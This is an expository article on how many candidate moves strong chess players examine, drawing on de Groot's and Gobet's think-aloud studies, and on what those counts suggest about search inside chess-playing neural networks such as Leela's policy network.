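# How many moves strong chess players consider, and what that suggests about search in neural networks

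## What is being compared, and what counts as considering a move?

Psychologists have long studied how chess players choose their moves, mostly by having them think aloud. Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players unfamiliar positions from tournament games and asked them to find a move as if the game were their own, while saying everything they thought. These records, called think-aloud protocols, are the basis of his account of chess thinking in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978). Researchers can count the moves a player looked at in a protocol, and there are usually few.

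Some researchers now ask whether neural networks trained to play chess work out future moves in some way or pick good moves by pattern alone. If a network does compare moves, several alternatives should presumably show up somewhere inside it, and the number of moves that human players consider could serve as a first guess at how many. How good that guess is depends heavily on what each human count includes.

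### The search tree

A player in a typical position has about 30 legal moves, according to Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the paper that laid out how a chess program could work. Each of those moves allows about 30 replies, so one move by each side already leads to roughly a thousand positions. On paper this makes a tree. The present position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each position at the end of a branch is a node from which more branches grow. A ply is one move by one side. (Chess players often say "move" for a turn by both sides, so looking three moves ahead in their sense means looking six plies ahead.)

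Shannon drew a tree small enough to work through by hand. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine positions at the end of the tree. The tree's width is three, because the player to move always has three choices, and its depth is two plies. It has 13 nodes, counting the root and the three positions after White's move.

Each of the nine end positions gets a number, higher when the position is better for White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so each White move is worth the lowest number among its three replies. In Shannon's example, the three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. In a deeper tree, the same process works back from the end positions to the root, taking the lowest value where Black chooses and the highest where White chooses.

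Searching every legal move six plies deep produces about a billion end positions, and Shannon estimated that a machine taking a millionth of a second over each would need more than 16 minutes per move. He therefore distinguished type A programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, from type B programs, which first screen the moves, rating checks and captures highly, and then search only the promising ones, to a greater depth. Almost all software for two-player games uses one of these approaches, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*. Strong human players clearly use the type B approach. The moves that a player or program examines at the root are called candidate moves, and psychologists also call them base moves.

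A player can look several moves ahead without comparing alternatives. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, show a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Someone who sees those three plies has looked ahead but followed only one line. Jenner and colleagues distinguish this from comparing several lines of play, for which they suggest the word "search". A player can also follow several lines from a single candidate move, for example by studying two different replies to one knight move.

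### A network that answers in one pass

A policy network is a neural network that takes a chess position and gives each legal move a probability. It does not build an explicit search tree. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network from Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with a separate search program that builds a tree, but they used the network alone.

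The network keeps a row of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. It has 15 layers, each a round of arithmetic in which the rows exchange information and change. Every position, easy or hard, goes through all 15 layers once, in order. This single run from input to output is called a forward pass. At the end, the network scores each move by combining the row for the piece's starting square with the row for its destination. It then removes the illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities that add up to one.

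Researchers can also read provisional move probabilities from a network's intermediate layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) does this for a position where three moves share about 96 per cent of the probability at layer 10 and one of them finishes with 93 per cent.

Such a network might find good moves by using a large stock of patterns. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and the current position is enough to show this. Some of the layers might instead do something closer to calculation. This is worth taking seriously because Leela's network was trained to produce in one pass what an earlier model's tree search had arrived at over many passes. But a network could also get good at that task through patterns, so the training doesn't show whether it calculates.

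Jenner and colleagues report signs of look-ahead along a single line but did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence of look-ahead along several lines. If a network does search by comparing lines, should we expect it to represent several candidate moves during a forward pass, and if so, would it represent two, four, or all thirty?

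### Why look at people at all?

Human experts are an attractive comparison because they report the lines they consider, so nobody has to infer that they search. They also play very well with very little search. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, notes that even grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, note that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched hundreds of millions of positions per second. They describe a trade-off in which knowledge can substitute for search. Programs like Deep Blue rely on search and people rely on knowledge, and both can play superbly.

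A network with 15 layers can't visit millions of positions one after another. If it searches, it probably considers few positions and uses learned knowledge to choose them, which seems closer to how a grandmaster searches than to how Deep Blue did. The numbers for human players are therefore a sensible starting point, but they may not apply to the network, because a brain and a forward pass work very differently.

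### Counting what a player considered

Even with a full transcript, "how many moves did she consider?" has several answers. Take an invented player with White, who thinks in five stretches:

| Stretch | What she follows | Depth in plies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A knight move and Black's reply | 2 |
| 2 | The same knight move and reply, then her own next move | 3 |
| 3 | A bishop capture and Black's recapture | 2 |
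| 4 | A queen check, which she rejects at once | 1 |
| 5 | The knight line from stretch 2, two plies further | 5 |

She has examined three candidate moves: the knight move, the capture and the check. Her calculation has five episodes, each a stretch that starts from a candidate move (de Groot's term is "fresh start"). Two of the episodes are re-investigations, which return to a move she had already examined. Gobet calls a re-investigation immediate when no other candidate came in between, as in stretch 2, and non-immediate when one did, as in stretch 5. She has reached eight different positions in her head. Her deepest line is five plies and her average is 2.6.

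So it could be correct to report that she "looked at" three, five or eight things. Researchers keep these numbers separate. *Thinking Aloud Indicators in Chess Players' Complex Problem-Solving in a Three-Move Experiment* (Przewoźnik and Biela, 2024), for instance, has separate measures for all the moves in a protocol, the fresh starts and the different options. A reader who mistakes fresh starts for different options will think players consider many more options than they do.

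It is also sometimes unclear whether a player considered a move. Before calculating anything, players usually spend a while on what Gobet describes as a rough evaluation without search, noting plans, threats and possible moves. Suppose our player says during this phase that a certain pawn push looks natural, and never returns to it. She thought of the move but didn't examine what would follow from it, so it is not a candidate move as defined above. But the queen check in stretch 4 also got only a moment's attention, and two people coding the same transcript could reasonably disagree about a case like this.

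### Three different counts

Time is the bigger source of confusion. People use "moves considered" for three counts that can differ for the same person and position.

- The different moves that a player examines over a whole deliberation, which may last many minutes. For the invented player this is three.
- The moves that come to mind within the first seconds. Suppose that the knight move, the queen check and the pawn push occurred to her straight away. That is three again, but a different three: she never examined the pawn push, and the bishop capture came to her only later.
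- The moves that she holds in mind at one instant. While she is deep in the knight line this may be just one. It may rise to two when she sets the knight move against the capture before deciding.

"Parallel candidates" are the moves a player has in mind at one instant. In a network, the closest equivalent of an instant is a layer, so the question is whether a single layer contains information about several candidate moves.

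Most human studies don't measure how many moves a player has in mind at once. Think-aloud protocols give the total number considered over a deliberation. Option-generation tasks, in which people list the moves that occur to them before they choose, give the moves that come to mind early. Neither method can measure the number in mind at once directly, because people name moves one at a time. Someone who names four moves in ten seconds may have had all four in mind from the start, or may have thought of each only after naming the one before.

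The total number of moves a player examines while deliberating is an upper limit on how many they can consider at once. A player who examines three moves in total is considering between one and three at any moment, which is a wide range when the dispute is about small numbers.

Chess programs can also examine many more moves than they compare at once. Shannon's type A program tries the first legal move on its internal board, goes through Black's replies, keeps the lowest value, and then does the same for the second legal move. It drops the worse of the two and repeats the process with the next move. In a position with 30 legal moves, it examines all 30 but never needs to keep results for more than two, the best so far and the one in progress. The program also stores a list of all the legal moves, but that list doesn't record their values. Similarly, a trace of a move inside a neural network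 could mean that the network is working out where the move leads, or only that it represents the move as legal.

### The effective number of candidates

A policy network raises one more problem of counting. It gives some probability, however tiny, to every legal move, so a count of the moves with any probability at all comes to about 30 in a typical position. Counting only those above some cut-off, say 5 per cent, is better, but the cut-off is arbitrary and a move at 4.9 per cent disappears. A common remedy is to weight the moves by their own probabilities. The effective number of candidates is one divided by the sum of the squared move probabilities:

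N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here n is the number of legal moves and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. If three moves each have probability 1/3, the squares add up to 1/3 and N is 3. If one move has all the probability, N is 1, and if 30 moves share it equally, N is 30. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two moves drawn independently from the distribution are the same.

In an invented position with 30 legal moves, the network gives one move a probability of 50 per cent, another 30 per cent and another 10 per cent, and the remaining 27 moves share the last 10 per cent equally. The squares of the three leading probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. The other 27 moves together add less than 0.0004, because squaring shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones. The sum is about 0.3504, so N is about 2.9. The network spreads its probability about as widely as it would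 over slightly fewer than three equally likely moves.

The formula measures how widely the network spreads probability across moves, not how many moves it compared. A network could compare six moves, calculate that five lose, and put 97 per cent of the probability on the sixth, giving an N of about 1.1. Another network might have learned only that strong players divide equally between three moves in a familiar opening position. It would give an N of 3 without looking a single ply ahead.

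## How many different moves do strong players consider?

Chess players examine four or five different moves on average when they think about a position for about fifteen minutes. De Groot's protocols show this, and Gobet found almost exactly the same figure when he repeated part of the work with Swiss players in 1986. The averages for particular skill levels are much less reliable, and they only weakly support the popular idea that stronger players consider fewer moves.

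### De Groot's protocols

De Groot's players ranged from ordinary club players to former world champions. His study predates the Elo rating, the numerical scale now used for chess strength, on which a strong club player is rated about 2000 and a typical grandmaster 2500. Gobet quotes later estimates of 2560 to 2690 for de Groot's six grandmasters in their best years.

Most of the positions were hard enough to occupy a player for 10 to 30 minutes. Three of them supplied most of the data. In position A, White has a winning capture, and a good player can more or less prove that it wins. Position B requires planning more than exact calculation. (It has two versions, B1 and B2, with B2 taken from the same game one move later.) Position C can't be solved by proof or planning, so the player has to try moves out and compare the results.

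De Groot asked his players to think aloud, reporting their thoughts as fully as possible and not holding back for fear of being wrong. He took down what they said by hand. The sessions lasted 14.6 minutes on average. He had ruled out asking players afterwards because nobody can reliably reconstruct more than a few minutes of thinking. He had also tested interruptions every two minutes on himself, and found that he couldn't pick up his train of thought normally after each one.

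To count candidate moves, he left out the initial phase of rough evaluation. He then wrote down the first move of each fresh start and gave each different move its own letter. One of his weaker players, for example, thought about position A for 16 minutes and made ten fresh starts. These began with only four different moves: a knight capture, a pawn advance, a rook move and the bishop move that the player finally chose.

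De Groot counted 46 protocols in this way:

| Position | Protocols | Different moves per player (mean) | Different moves, all players together | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 4.8 | 22 | 56 |
| B1 | 6 | 3.3 | 10 | 35 |
| B2 | 5 | 5.2 | 9 | 40 |
| C | 5 | 5.6 | 10 | 37 |
| Others | 11 | 4.0 | – | – |
| All | 46 | 4.5 | – | – |

In the four positions with full figures, the average player examined between 9 and 15 per cent of the legal moves. The average number of moves examined also varied fairly little, from 3.3 to 5.6, although the positions pose quite different problems.

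The fourth column shows that the players did not all consider the same moves. Position A has nearly twice as many legal moves as Shannon's typical position. The average player considered fewer than five of them, but the 19 players together considered 22, and on average only about four players considered each of those 22. The low average per player therefore doesn't show that only five moves in a position are worth a competent person's attention.

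Some individual players were also far from the average. One master, de Groot's M2, examined 11 different moves in position A, while nobody else in de Groot's material examined more than nine. De Groot thought M2 was less intuitively selective than the other masters and more inclined to try things out. But this was only a tendency. In one of the easier positions, he spent three minutes examining a single move and then played it.

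De Groot left three more protocols out of the count. In one, the player replied at once and said nothing else. In another, a master repeatedly searched for a winning combination that he couldn't find. In the third, the player thought almost entirely about plans, and the few moves that came up did not represent that thinking at all. Counting candidate moves therefore fits some kinds of chess thinking better than others.

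### The Swiss replication

Gobet used only position A, the one for which de Groot had the most data. He tested 51 Swiss men and dropped three who already knew the position. The remaining 48, aged 18 to 33, fell into four groups of 12 by rating: masters (2200 to 2450), experts (2000 to 2200), class A players (1800 to 2000) and class B players (1600 to 1800). They received de Groot's instructions in French or German, could not move the pieces, and had up to 30 minutes. Unlike de Groot, Gobet recorded the sessions on tape.

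The experiment was added to the end of a study of how players react when their results seem unrelated to what they do. Earlier in the session, all the players had taken a short computer lesson on positions with an isolated queen's pawn, meaning a pawn on the queen's file with no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files. They had also answered quizzes in which they chose between two suggested moves. Position A contains an isolated queen's pawn. Gobet thinks it unlikely that these tasks changed how the players thought, partly because of what they told him afterwards. He also found no difference between the three groups in the original study, which had received different kinds of feedback. But every player took the lesson, so we can't tell by comparing those groups whether the lesson itself led players to consider certain moves or to dismiss others more quickly.

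For comparison, Gobet took figures for position A from de Groot's book. He could use only 14 protocols because the others were unavailable or came from sessions with a different procedure. The table gives the mean number of different candidate moves, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much the players in a group varied) in brackets.

| Level | De Groot's players | Gobet's players |
|---|---|---|
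| Grandmasters | 4.2 (1.3), 5 players | – |
| Masters | 8.0 (4.2), 2 players | 3.2 (2.7), 12 players |
| Experts | 3.4 (1.5), 5 players | 4.8 (2.2), 12 players |
| Class A | 6.0 (2.8), 2 players, classes A to C together | 6.5 (2.8), 12 players |
| Class B | – | 4.8 (2.9), 12 players |
| All levels | 4.7 (2.4), 14 players | 4.8 (2.8), 48 players |

The bottom row is the most solid result in the table. The two studies were done more than forty years apart, in different languages, with different recording methods and a different mix of players, yet their averages differ by a tenth of a move. The agreement may be partly luck, since de Groot's sample was stronger and much smaller. It also covers only one position. But de Groot's other positions gave averages fairly close to this one, so "four or five" is a fair summary for serious players who have a quarter of an hour and a real problem to solve.

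### Do stronger players consider fewer?

In the Swiss data, masters examined about half as many moves as class A players, and in an overall test, the four groups differed by more than chance would usually produce. But when Gobet compared the groups in pairs, only the gap between masters and class A players was statistically significant.

The class B players were the weakest group, but they examined 4.8 moves, the same number as the experts. If the count fell steadily as skill rose, they would have examined the most. A player can evidently consider few moves either because he sees at once which ones matter or because few occur to him, and the count alone doesn't show which.

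Players within each group also varied widely. About five of the 12 class A players examined between nine and 11 moves. For the group to average 6.5, the other seven must have averaged between three and five, much like the experts. Seven of the 12 masters examined three moves or fewer. But the masters' standard deviation is almost as large as their mean, and since nobody can examine fewer than one move, a few of them must have examined many more than three. By the published figures, skill group accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the number of candidates, and the rest is among players of the same level.

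De Groot's own data do not show grandmasters considering fewer moves than strong club players either. His five grandmasters examined 4.2 moves on average, and his five experts examined 3.4. That difference means little, because with groups this small only a gap of about two moves would have been statistically significant. He could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

The figure of 8.0 for de Groot's masters deserves even less weight. It is the average of two players. One was M2, who examined 11 moves, so the other must have examined five. Gobet reports that his Swiss masters were significantly more selective than de Groot's, but that comparison depends heavily on M2, whom de Groot had already singled out as unusual.

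These small numbers bear on a dispute about what explains chess skill. Some psychologists explain it mainly by pattern recognition. They hold that masters have learned thousands of typical configurations, each of which brings good moves to mind. On this view, strong players should examine fewer candidates because they never think of the poor ones. The British psychologist Dennis Holding put more weight on search and gave no particular reason to expect a difference in the number of candidates. Gobet counts his result as support for pattern recognition. The contrast between masters and class A players fits that theory, but the low count for class B does not follow from it without some further assumption about why weaker players run out of moves to consider.

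Another, simpler explanation for part of the masters' low count is that they stopped sooner. They took 11.3 minutes on average, compared with 18.5 for class A players, although the differences in time between the groups were too irregular to be significant. All four groups took up new moves at about the same rate, about one every two and a half minutes. If masters were simply screening out more moves as they went, one might expect them to take up new ones more slowly.

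Players are especially likely to stop searching early in position A because it has a winning move, and a player who is convinced that a move wins has no reason to examine others. De Groot noted that his grandmasters, and many of the other players, mainly had to find and calculate the best move in this position, with little need to show that the alternatives were worse. Gobet scored each choice from 0 for a losing move to 5 for the winning one, and the Swiss masters averaged 4.6, against 2.3 for class A. The masters' 3.2 candidates may therefore partly reflect a problem that they could solve and the class A players mostly couldn't. Masters might consider more moves in a position with no clear answer. One of de Groot's grandmasters examined six different moves in position B2.

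De Groot's players also differ from the Swiss in the rate at which they took up new moves. His grandmasters took up 0.45 new moves a minute, against 0.29 for his experts. The psychologist Neil Charness found this difference statistically significant in a re-analysis that Gobet cites. The grandmasters considered slightly more candidates in less time, but the number of candidates cannot explain why the moves they chose were so much better, scoring 4.8 for quality against the experts' 2.6.

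Gobet and Charness describe masters as narrowing the possible moves to three or four plausible alternatives. That agrees with the averages for the Swiss masters and de Groot's grandmasters, but also with the average for de Groot's experts, who were much weaker players. The figure is therefore better read as describing good players in general than masters in particular. It is also imprecise. Given the spread within each group, a 95 per cent range for the true average is about 1.5 to 4.9 moves for players like the Swiss masters and about 2.6 to 5.8 for players like de Groot's grandmasters.

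### How de Groot's result gets distorted

According to Gobet, De Groot mainly compared grandmasters with experts, and he found few differences among players of at least expert strength. This finding is often simplified to the claim that good and bad players search in the same way. Even Gobet first says that players "of various levels of skill" did not differ in the broad structure of their thinking, which a reader could easily take to include beginners.

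De Groot's experts were strong amateurs, roughly comparable to Swiss players rated between 2000 and 2200. Most people who play chess at a club would lose to them. Contrasting experts with grandmasters sounds odd because "expert" ordinarily suggests someone at the top of a field, but calling the experts "amateurs" or "ordinary players" would understate their strength. They examined about as many moves as grandmasters did, but that doesn't show that beginners do too.

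De Groot did see differences in his weaker players, who often went through many moves without ever returning to one. He regarded this as a shortcoming in how they organised their thinking. One of them examined nine different moves in position A, about twice the average, and returned to none of them in 28 minutes.

The Swiss study included weaker players but still had no novices, since reaching a rating of 1600 takes regular tournament play. Neither experiment measured how many moves a beginner considers.

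In de Groot's counts, strong club players were already quite selective, so it is also a distortion to say that grandmasters play well because they consider fewer moves than everyone else. De Groot was struck by how selective chess players are, but he was comparing people with computer programs.

### What the protocols leave out

A count taken from a protocol depends on what the player said and on what the coder accepted as an examined move. The coder's influence is easy to see in a protocol from a 24-year-old expert rated 2001, which Gobet prints in full.

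During the first two minutes, the player says the first move that comes to mind is a knight move to e4. He calls it dangerous because of a black bishop on c6 and says he will have to check it later. He never examines it as a first move, so it isn't counted. A minute and a half later, he remarks that a bishop move to h6 doesn't look good and drops it after about six seconds, but this move is counted. The published total for this player is eight candidate moves. For four of them, he never gets as far as a reply by Black, so a stricter coder who required at least one reply would have counted four. A more lenient coder who included the knight move would have counted nine. The count for the same 13 minutes of thought could therefore range from four to nine, a larger difference than the one between the group averages in the table.

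Comparisons between groups can still be valid despite this, as long as one coder applies the same rule to everybody. The absolute number is more easily distorted, and that is the number anyone would want to apply to a neural network.

Unspoken thoughts are harder to measure. De Groot listed several reasons for gaps in his protocols. Players are unaware of some steps and have no ready words for some thoughts. Other steps go by faster than speech, so the player must either skip them or slow down to report them. A player may also keep quiet about a step on purpose, perhaps after noticing a mistake in it. All of these gaps lower the count of moves.

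Players also often fell silent between stretches of calculation, when they would sit back and let their eyes wander over the board. De Groot believed that new moves occurred to players in these pauses, but he found little about them in the protocols. A move that a player thought of then and rejected within a second or two would usually have gone unrecorded.

Strong players can find a move very quickly. In a separate experiment in 1944, de Groot showed a position to the former world champion Max Euwe for five seconds. Euwe could place all 22 pieces correctly, and he reported that a rook capture had already struck him as worth considering. In the Swiss protocols, players named only about four positions a minute. Gobet takes this slow pace as a sign of a limit on how fast people can work through positions in their heads. The pace could also partly reflect how long it takes to talk. If so, players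 had plenty of time to consider other moves between the ones they named.

This could also distort comparisons between skill levels. If masters reject bad moves faster than weaker players do, they will leave more of them unspoken, and their counts will fall further below the true number. Some of the gap between the Swiss masters and the class A players might then come from differences in what they said aloud, though we can't tell from either experiment how much.

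Other influences could raise the count. A player told to say everything may mention moves he would normally have passed over, and when he explains a rejection aloud, a coder can end up recording a passing thought as an episode. Players may also consider more candidates in an experiment than in a real game, where they have already been thinking about the position for several moves. De Groot's players had not seen the position before and had to look around first.

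Two observations suggest that the errors are not enormous, at least for moves that players examine at any length. First, the average number of candidates hardly changed when a tape recorder replaced handwritten notes, though the recorder should have caught remarks that a note-taker would miss. This comparison is imperfect because the players changed too. Second, a player who said little could still name many moves. The weaker player who examined nine moves in position A was the least talkative that de Groot mentions, producing fewer than half as many lines a minute as the most talkative.

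The count is probably too low if "considering" a move includes any move that crossed the player's mind, and about right if it means exploring the move for a while. Because it can miss moves, the count also isn't a safe upper limit on how many a player has in mind at once. A player who names three candidates in fifteen minutes may at some moment have had five in mind, including two they never mentioned.

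## Do players weigh moves side by side or one at a time?

Chess players mostly calculate one move at a time. They follow a line from one candidate move, break off, and then either start again on the same candidate or turn to another. When they compare moves, they are usually comparing the results of calculations made minutes apart. A player who examines four or five moves in a quarter of an hour is therefore probably calculating only one at any moment, with some memory of how the others turned out.

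### Progressive deepening

In de Groot's longer protocols, players rarely finish evaluating a move the first time they look at it. They examine it briefly, leave it, and return later to calculate further ahead and check more replies. De Groot called this progressive deepening.

- Orientation, the rough evaluation before any calculation, which took about three minutes on average.
- Exploration. He tries moves out a few plies deep, often along a single sample line, and puts aside those that disappoint him.
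- Investigation. He searches more seriously for something specific, with more variations and longer ones.
- Proof. He tries to convince himself that his intended move is right, which can mean showing that the other moves achieve less.

The expert whose protocol Gobet prints in full gives a small example. In his sixth episode, he suggests advancing a pawn to b4, says what it would do for his position, and considers no reply. He then spends five episodes on other ideas. Nearly five minutes later he returns to the pawn move, follows it nine plies deep, and plays it. (It was a poor choice, scoring 1 out of 5, so a deeper second look is no guarantee of quality.)

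In de Groot's account, a player has some idea of how much the position should yield, and he drops a move when its results fall short of that, even though he may want the move again later. He is usually comparing the move with this expectation, which he can do without having a second move in mind.

How firmly a player rejects a move depends on the evidence against it. A line that loses a piece counts against the move more than one that leads to a slight positional disadvantage. He also rejects it more firmly if he has covered most of the opponent's replies and his lines end in quiet positions that he can judge with confidence. Early on, however, he will set a move aside on weak evidence. One of de Groot's masters set aside the winning capture in position A after a brief look, because another bishop move might prove even stronger and save him from calculating all the variations of the capture.

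A player can easily return to a move he dropped on weak evidence. If no other move meets his expectations, he lowers them, and a move that had seemed inadequate may now be the best available. This time he demands more proof, so he calculates further and looks at more replies. De Groot thought that this gradual rise in the standard of proof produced progressive deepening.

By the last phase, the purpose of calculating has also changed, from finding a good move to proving that a favourite is better than the alternatives. A bad result for one of those alternatives is now welcome, though it would have been a disappointment while the player was still searching. The proof is seldom complete, and players often decide on an impression or a feeling that the move must be right.

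De Groot admitted that only the longer protocols show this pattern clearly, and he partly used his own judgement to decide where each phase began and ended. The returns are easier to count.

### How often players come back to a move

C2, the weaker player who made ten fresh starts in position A, went back to his moves in both ways. De Groot labelled each candidate move with a letter, giving better moves earlier letters. Here c is a knight capture, f is an advance of the rook's pawn, l is a rook move, and e is the bishop move that C2 eventually played.

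| Episode | Move | Kind of episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | New move |
| 2 | c | Immediate re-investigation |
| 3 | c | Immediate re-investigation |
| 4 | f | New move |
| 5 | l | New move |
| 6 | c | Non-immediate re-investigation |
| 7 | e | New move |
| 8 | f | Non-immediate re-investigation |
| 9 | e | Non-immediate re-investigation |
| 10 | e | Immediate re-investigation |

C2's ten episodes form seven runs (ccc, f, l, c, e, f, ee) and cover only four different moves. Three of the episodes are immediate re-investigations and three are non-immediate. In general:

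episodes = different moves + immediate re-investigations + non-immediate re-investigations

For C2, that is 10 = 4 + 3 + 3. The average over de Groot's 46 protocols is 8.8 = 4.5 + 2.4 + 1.9. The last two terms count returns to a move the player had already examined, so nearly half of all episodes were returns.

Players re-examined a move immediately in 87 per cent of the protocols, and returned to one after considering others in 63 per cent. Only two of the 46 players' protocols contained neither. In 11 per cent, the player considered the same move on four or five separate occasions.

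The figures for immediate re-investigation are the less reliable of the two, because a player who starts again with the same first move may simply be working through its variations in order. De Groot therefore looked for another sign of a fresh start, such as a pause, a general remark or a changed opinion of the position. A switch to another move is much easier to spot.

Players returned to moves they had already considered more often when the choice was hard. Returns to a move after examining others (non-immediate re-investigations) averaged 1.4 in position A, where one move wins, and 3.8 in position C, which has no clear solution. De Groot concluded that the difficulty of the position mattered more than a player's habit of hesitating.

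Players' final choices differed between positions in a similar way. In position A, 18 of 19 players chose the move they had examined last. In position B1, 3 of 6 went back to an earlier move, as did 2 of 5 in position C. The samples are very small, but they suggest that players decide by comparing moves mainly when no move is convincing on its own.

De Groot's master M2 shows how such a comparison can work. In position B1 he examined a rook move five times, with other moves in between, and then judged a line from it to be perhaps "not so crazy". After looking at that line once more, he tried a bishop move, which he found too slow, and a pawn move, which he called nonsense. He then played the rook move without calculating it again. De Groot inferred that M2 had kept it as a move he could play if he found nothing better. M2 was comparing the bishop and pawn moves with a move he had already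 calculated.

### Do masters stay with a move for longer?

The Swiss players in Gobet's replication also returned to their candidates often. The table also gives the number of positions they mentioned per episode, calculated by dividing the average number of positions by the average number of episodes.

| Level | Episodes | Immediate re-investigations | Non-immediate re-investigations | Positions per episode | Mean longest line per episode (plies) |
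|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 9.2 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Experts | 10.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Class A | 12.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Class B | 8.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Masters and class A players each returned to earlier moves about six times. But when masters began a new episode, they stayed with the same move about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for class A players.

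The difference in average immediate re-investigations falls just short of statistical significance, and the difference for non-immediate ones is further from it. Gobet also recorded the most times in a row that each player examined the same move. This maximum averaged 5.2 for masters and 2.5 for class A players, a significant difference.

Gobet's result fits the theory that masters recognise good moves quickly and so have less reason to switch between moves. But the masters may also have stayed with one move because they had found the right one in this position. A player wants to look further into a line that is going well, and will try something else if their lines keep failing. De Groot's grandmasters and experts do not show the same contrast. In position A, his grandmasters averaged 1.8 immediate and 0.8 non-immediate re-investigations, and his experts averaged 2.0 and 1.0.

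Returning to a move is also not a sign of skill in itself. Some of de Groot's weak players never did it, but in the Swiss study class A players returned to a move after examining others more often than any other group.

### How narrow is a single visit?

The last two columns of the table suggest that an episode is nearly a single line, and that players rarely weigh several continuations at each step while calculating a candidate. The masters mentioned 6.3 positions per episode, and their longest line in an episode averaged 5.0 plies. A line of five plies contains five positions after the starting one, so only about 1.3 positions per episode lay outside the longest line. At the other levels, the figure is about one.

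These figures divide one average by another. Players with many episodes count for more in such a ratio, so averaging each player's own ratio might give a somewhat different result. De Groot's data can't be used to check this, because the mean depths published for his players were estimated by dividing positions by episodes.

The expert's printed protocol is a better check. Eight of his 12 episodes follow one line, and six of those eight consist of a single move. The other four each branch once, between two possible replies by Black. He never compares two continuations of his own within an episode.

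Newell and Simon (1964) found nearly the same thing much earlier. *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* analyzes in detail one recorded protocol of position A, from a college chess club member weaker than class A. In almost 17 minutes, he started 23 lines, beginning with eight different moves, and reached 63 positions beyond the one on the board. He followed most lines without branching and nearly always returned to the actual position before starting the next.

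Newell and Simon also counted how many moves he proposed at each step inside these lines. At 53 points he had to propose a move he had not yet tried there. He proposed one move at 43 of these points, two at nine, and three at one. Seven of the ten points with more than one move were choices for Black, so he too was more likely to consider alternatives for his opponent than for himself.

This is one player, and not a strong one, but his behaviour agrees with the averages from the Swiss study. Players cover several moves mainly by examining different candidates on separate visits, and within each visit they consider close to one move per position.

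### What happens to the other moves in the meantime?

While a player calculates one candidate move, he must remember something about the others to compare them or return to the best one. De Groot found that when a plan seems exhausted, players often return to the move that came closest to working. To do this, they need to remember roughly how well each move did, but not every position they calculated.

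Newell and Simon worked out how little a player would need to remember. A program that finishes one branch before starting the next must keep track of the whole line leading to its current position. One that examines every position at a given depth before going deeper must store all of them. Under the scheme that best fitted their player, he needs to remember only a short summary of each candidate move and the position he is imagining, which he can store as a few changes to the board in front of him. If he loses track, he loses only the current episode and starts again from the position on the board.

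In Newell and Simon's scheme, the summary records how good the candidate move looks so far and which kinds of reply the player has already considered. This lets him calculate ordinary replies on the first visit and stranger ones later. Newell and Simon said they could show only that such a scheme would be enough to produce the protocol, and they acknowledged that the player might have been doing something else.

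They also proposed that a player stays with a candidate move after a good result and leaves it after a bad one. Of 21 relevant episodes, 16 followed this rule and two broke it. In the other three, a different rule took priority. Because they derived the rule from the same protocol, these counts show how well the rule describes one player but don't test it independently.

Players who follow this rule can go for long stretches without comparing candidates. The college player found early on that a bishop capture seemed to win a piece for a pawn. He then looked quickly at five other ideas, got nothing from them, and came back to the capture because he remembered that result. But of the 74 steps at which he had to choose a continuation, 21 repeated one he had already made. He may have retraced some steps to rebuild a position he could no longer see clearly, and others because they were a convenient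 way into a new variation.

The only general guide to how many candidate moves a player could keep in mind side by side is Gobet's estimate that short-term memory holds perhaps four chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of items that a person remembers as one unit, such as a castled king with its usual pawns for a chess player.

A limit of four chunks doesn't necessarily mean that a player can hold four candidate moves at once. The line he is calculating also takes up room, which should leave less for the other moves, but several moves that belong to one plan might form a single chunk. M2, for instance, spent much of his time undecided between attacking the king and blocking White's pawns, and each plan involved several moves.

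A player may also store his judgments of moves in long-term memory. Gobet estimates that storing a new chunk there takes about eight seconds, and the Swiss masters spent about a minute on an average episode, which is ample time to store the conclusion that a knight capture gains nothing. A player could therefore know the results for six moves while actively thinking about only one or two.

### Could speech be hiding parallel thought?

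Because people name moves one at a time, a think-aloud protocol would look serial even if the thinking were not.

The gaps in the protocols also affect this question. Przewoźnik and Biela regard the sequence of candidate moves as more reliable than the record of single moves, because each candidate usually comes with a whole variation. If a player silently works through a variation, the experimenter should at least notice a long pause. Newell and Simon judged that unspoken positions could at most double the total in a protocol, which for their player would still be fewer than eight positions a minute.

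If a player doesn't mention a position, he didn't necessarily consider it in parallel with another, because he may have gone silently through several moves in a row. But de Groot did see signs that thoughts overlap. Towards the end of a line, a player's voice sometimes dropped or became unclear, apparently because his mind was already on something else. This suggests that a player can start noticing another move before he has finished talking about the present one.

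Calculating one move can also lead a player to another. One of de Groot's grandmasters found the winning capture in position A only after six minutes, as White's second move in a line that began with a rook move. The college player found a queen move three moves into one line and immediately tried it as a first move. The candidates are therefore less separate than a list of episodes makes them look, though the calculations still happen one after another.

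The best evidence that players calculate one line at a time is that they constantly go back to the position on the board and replay the same first moves of a line. A player who could follow several lines at once and keep his place in each would have little need to do this. Having to think aloud is a poor explanation by itself, since a player could just as easily say that he was resuming a line at the fifth ply.

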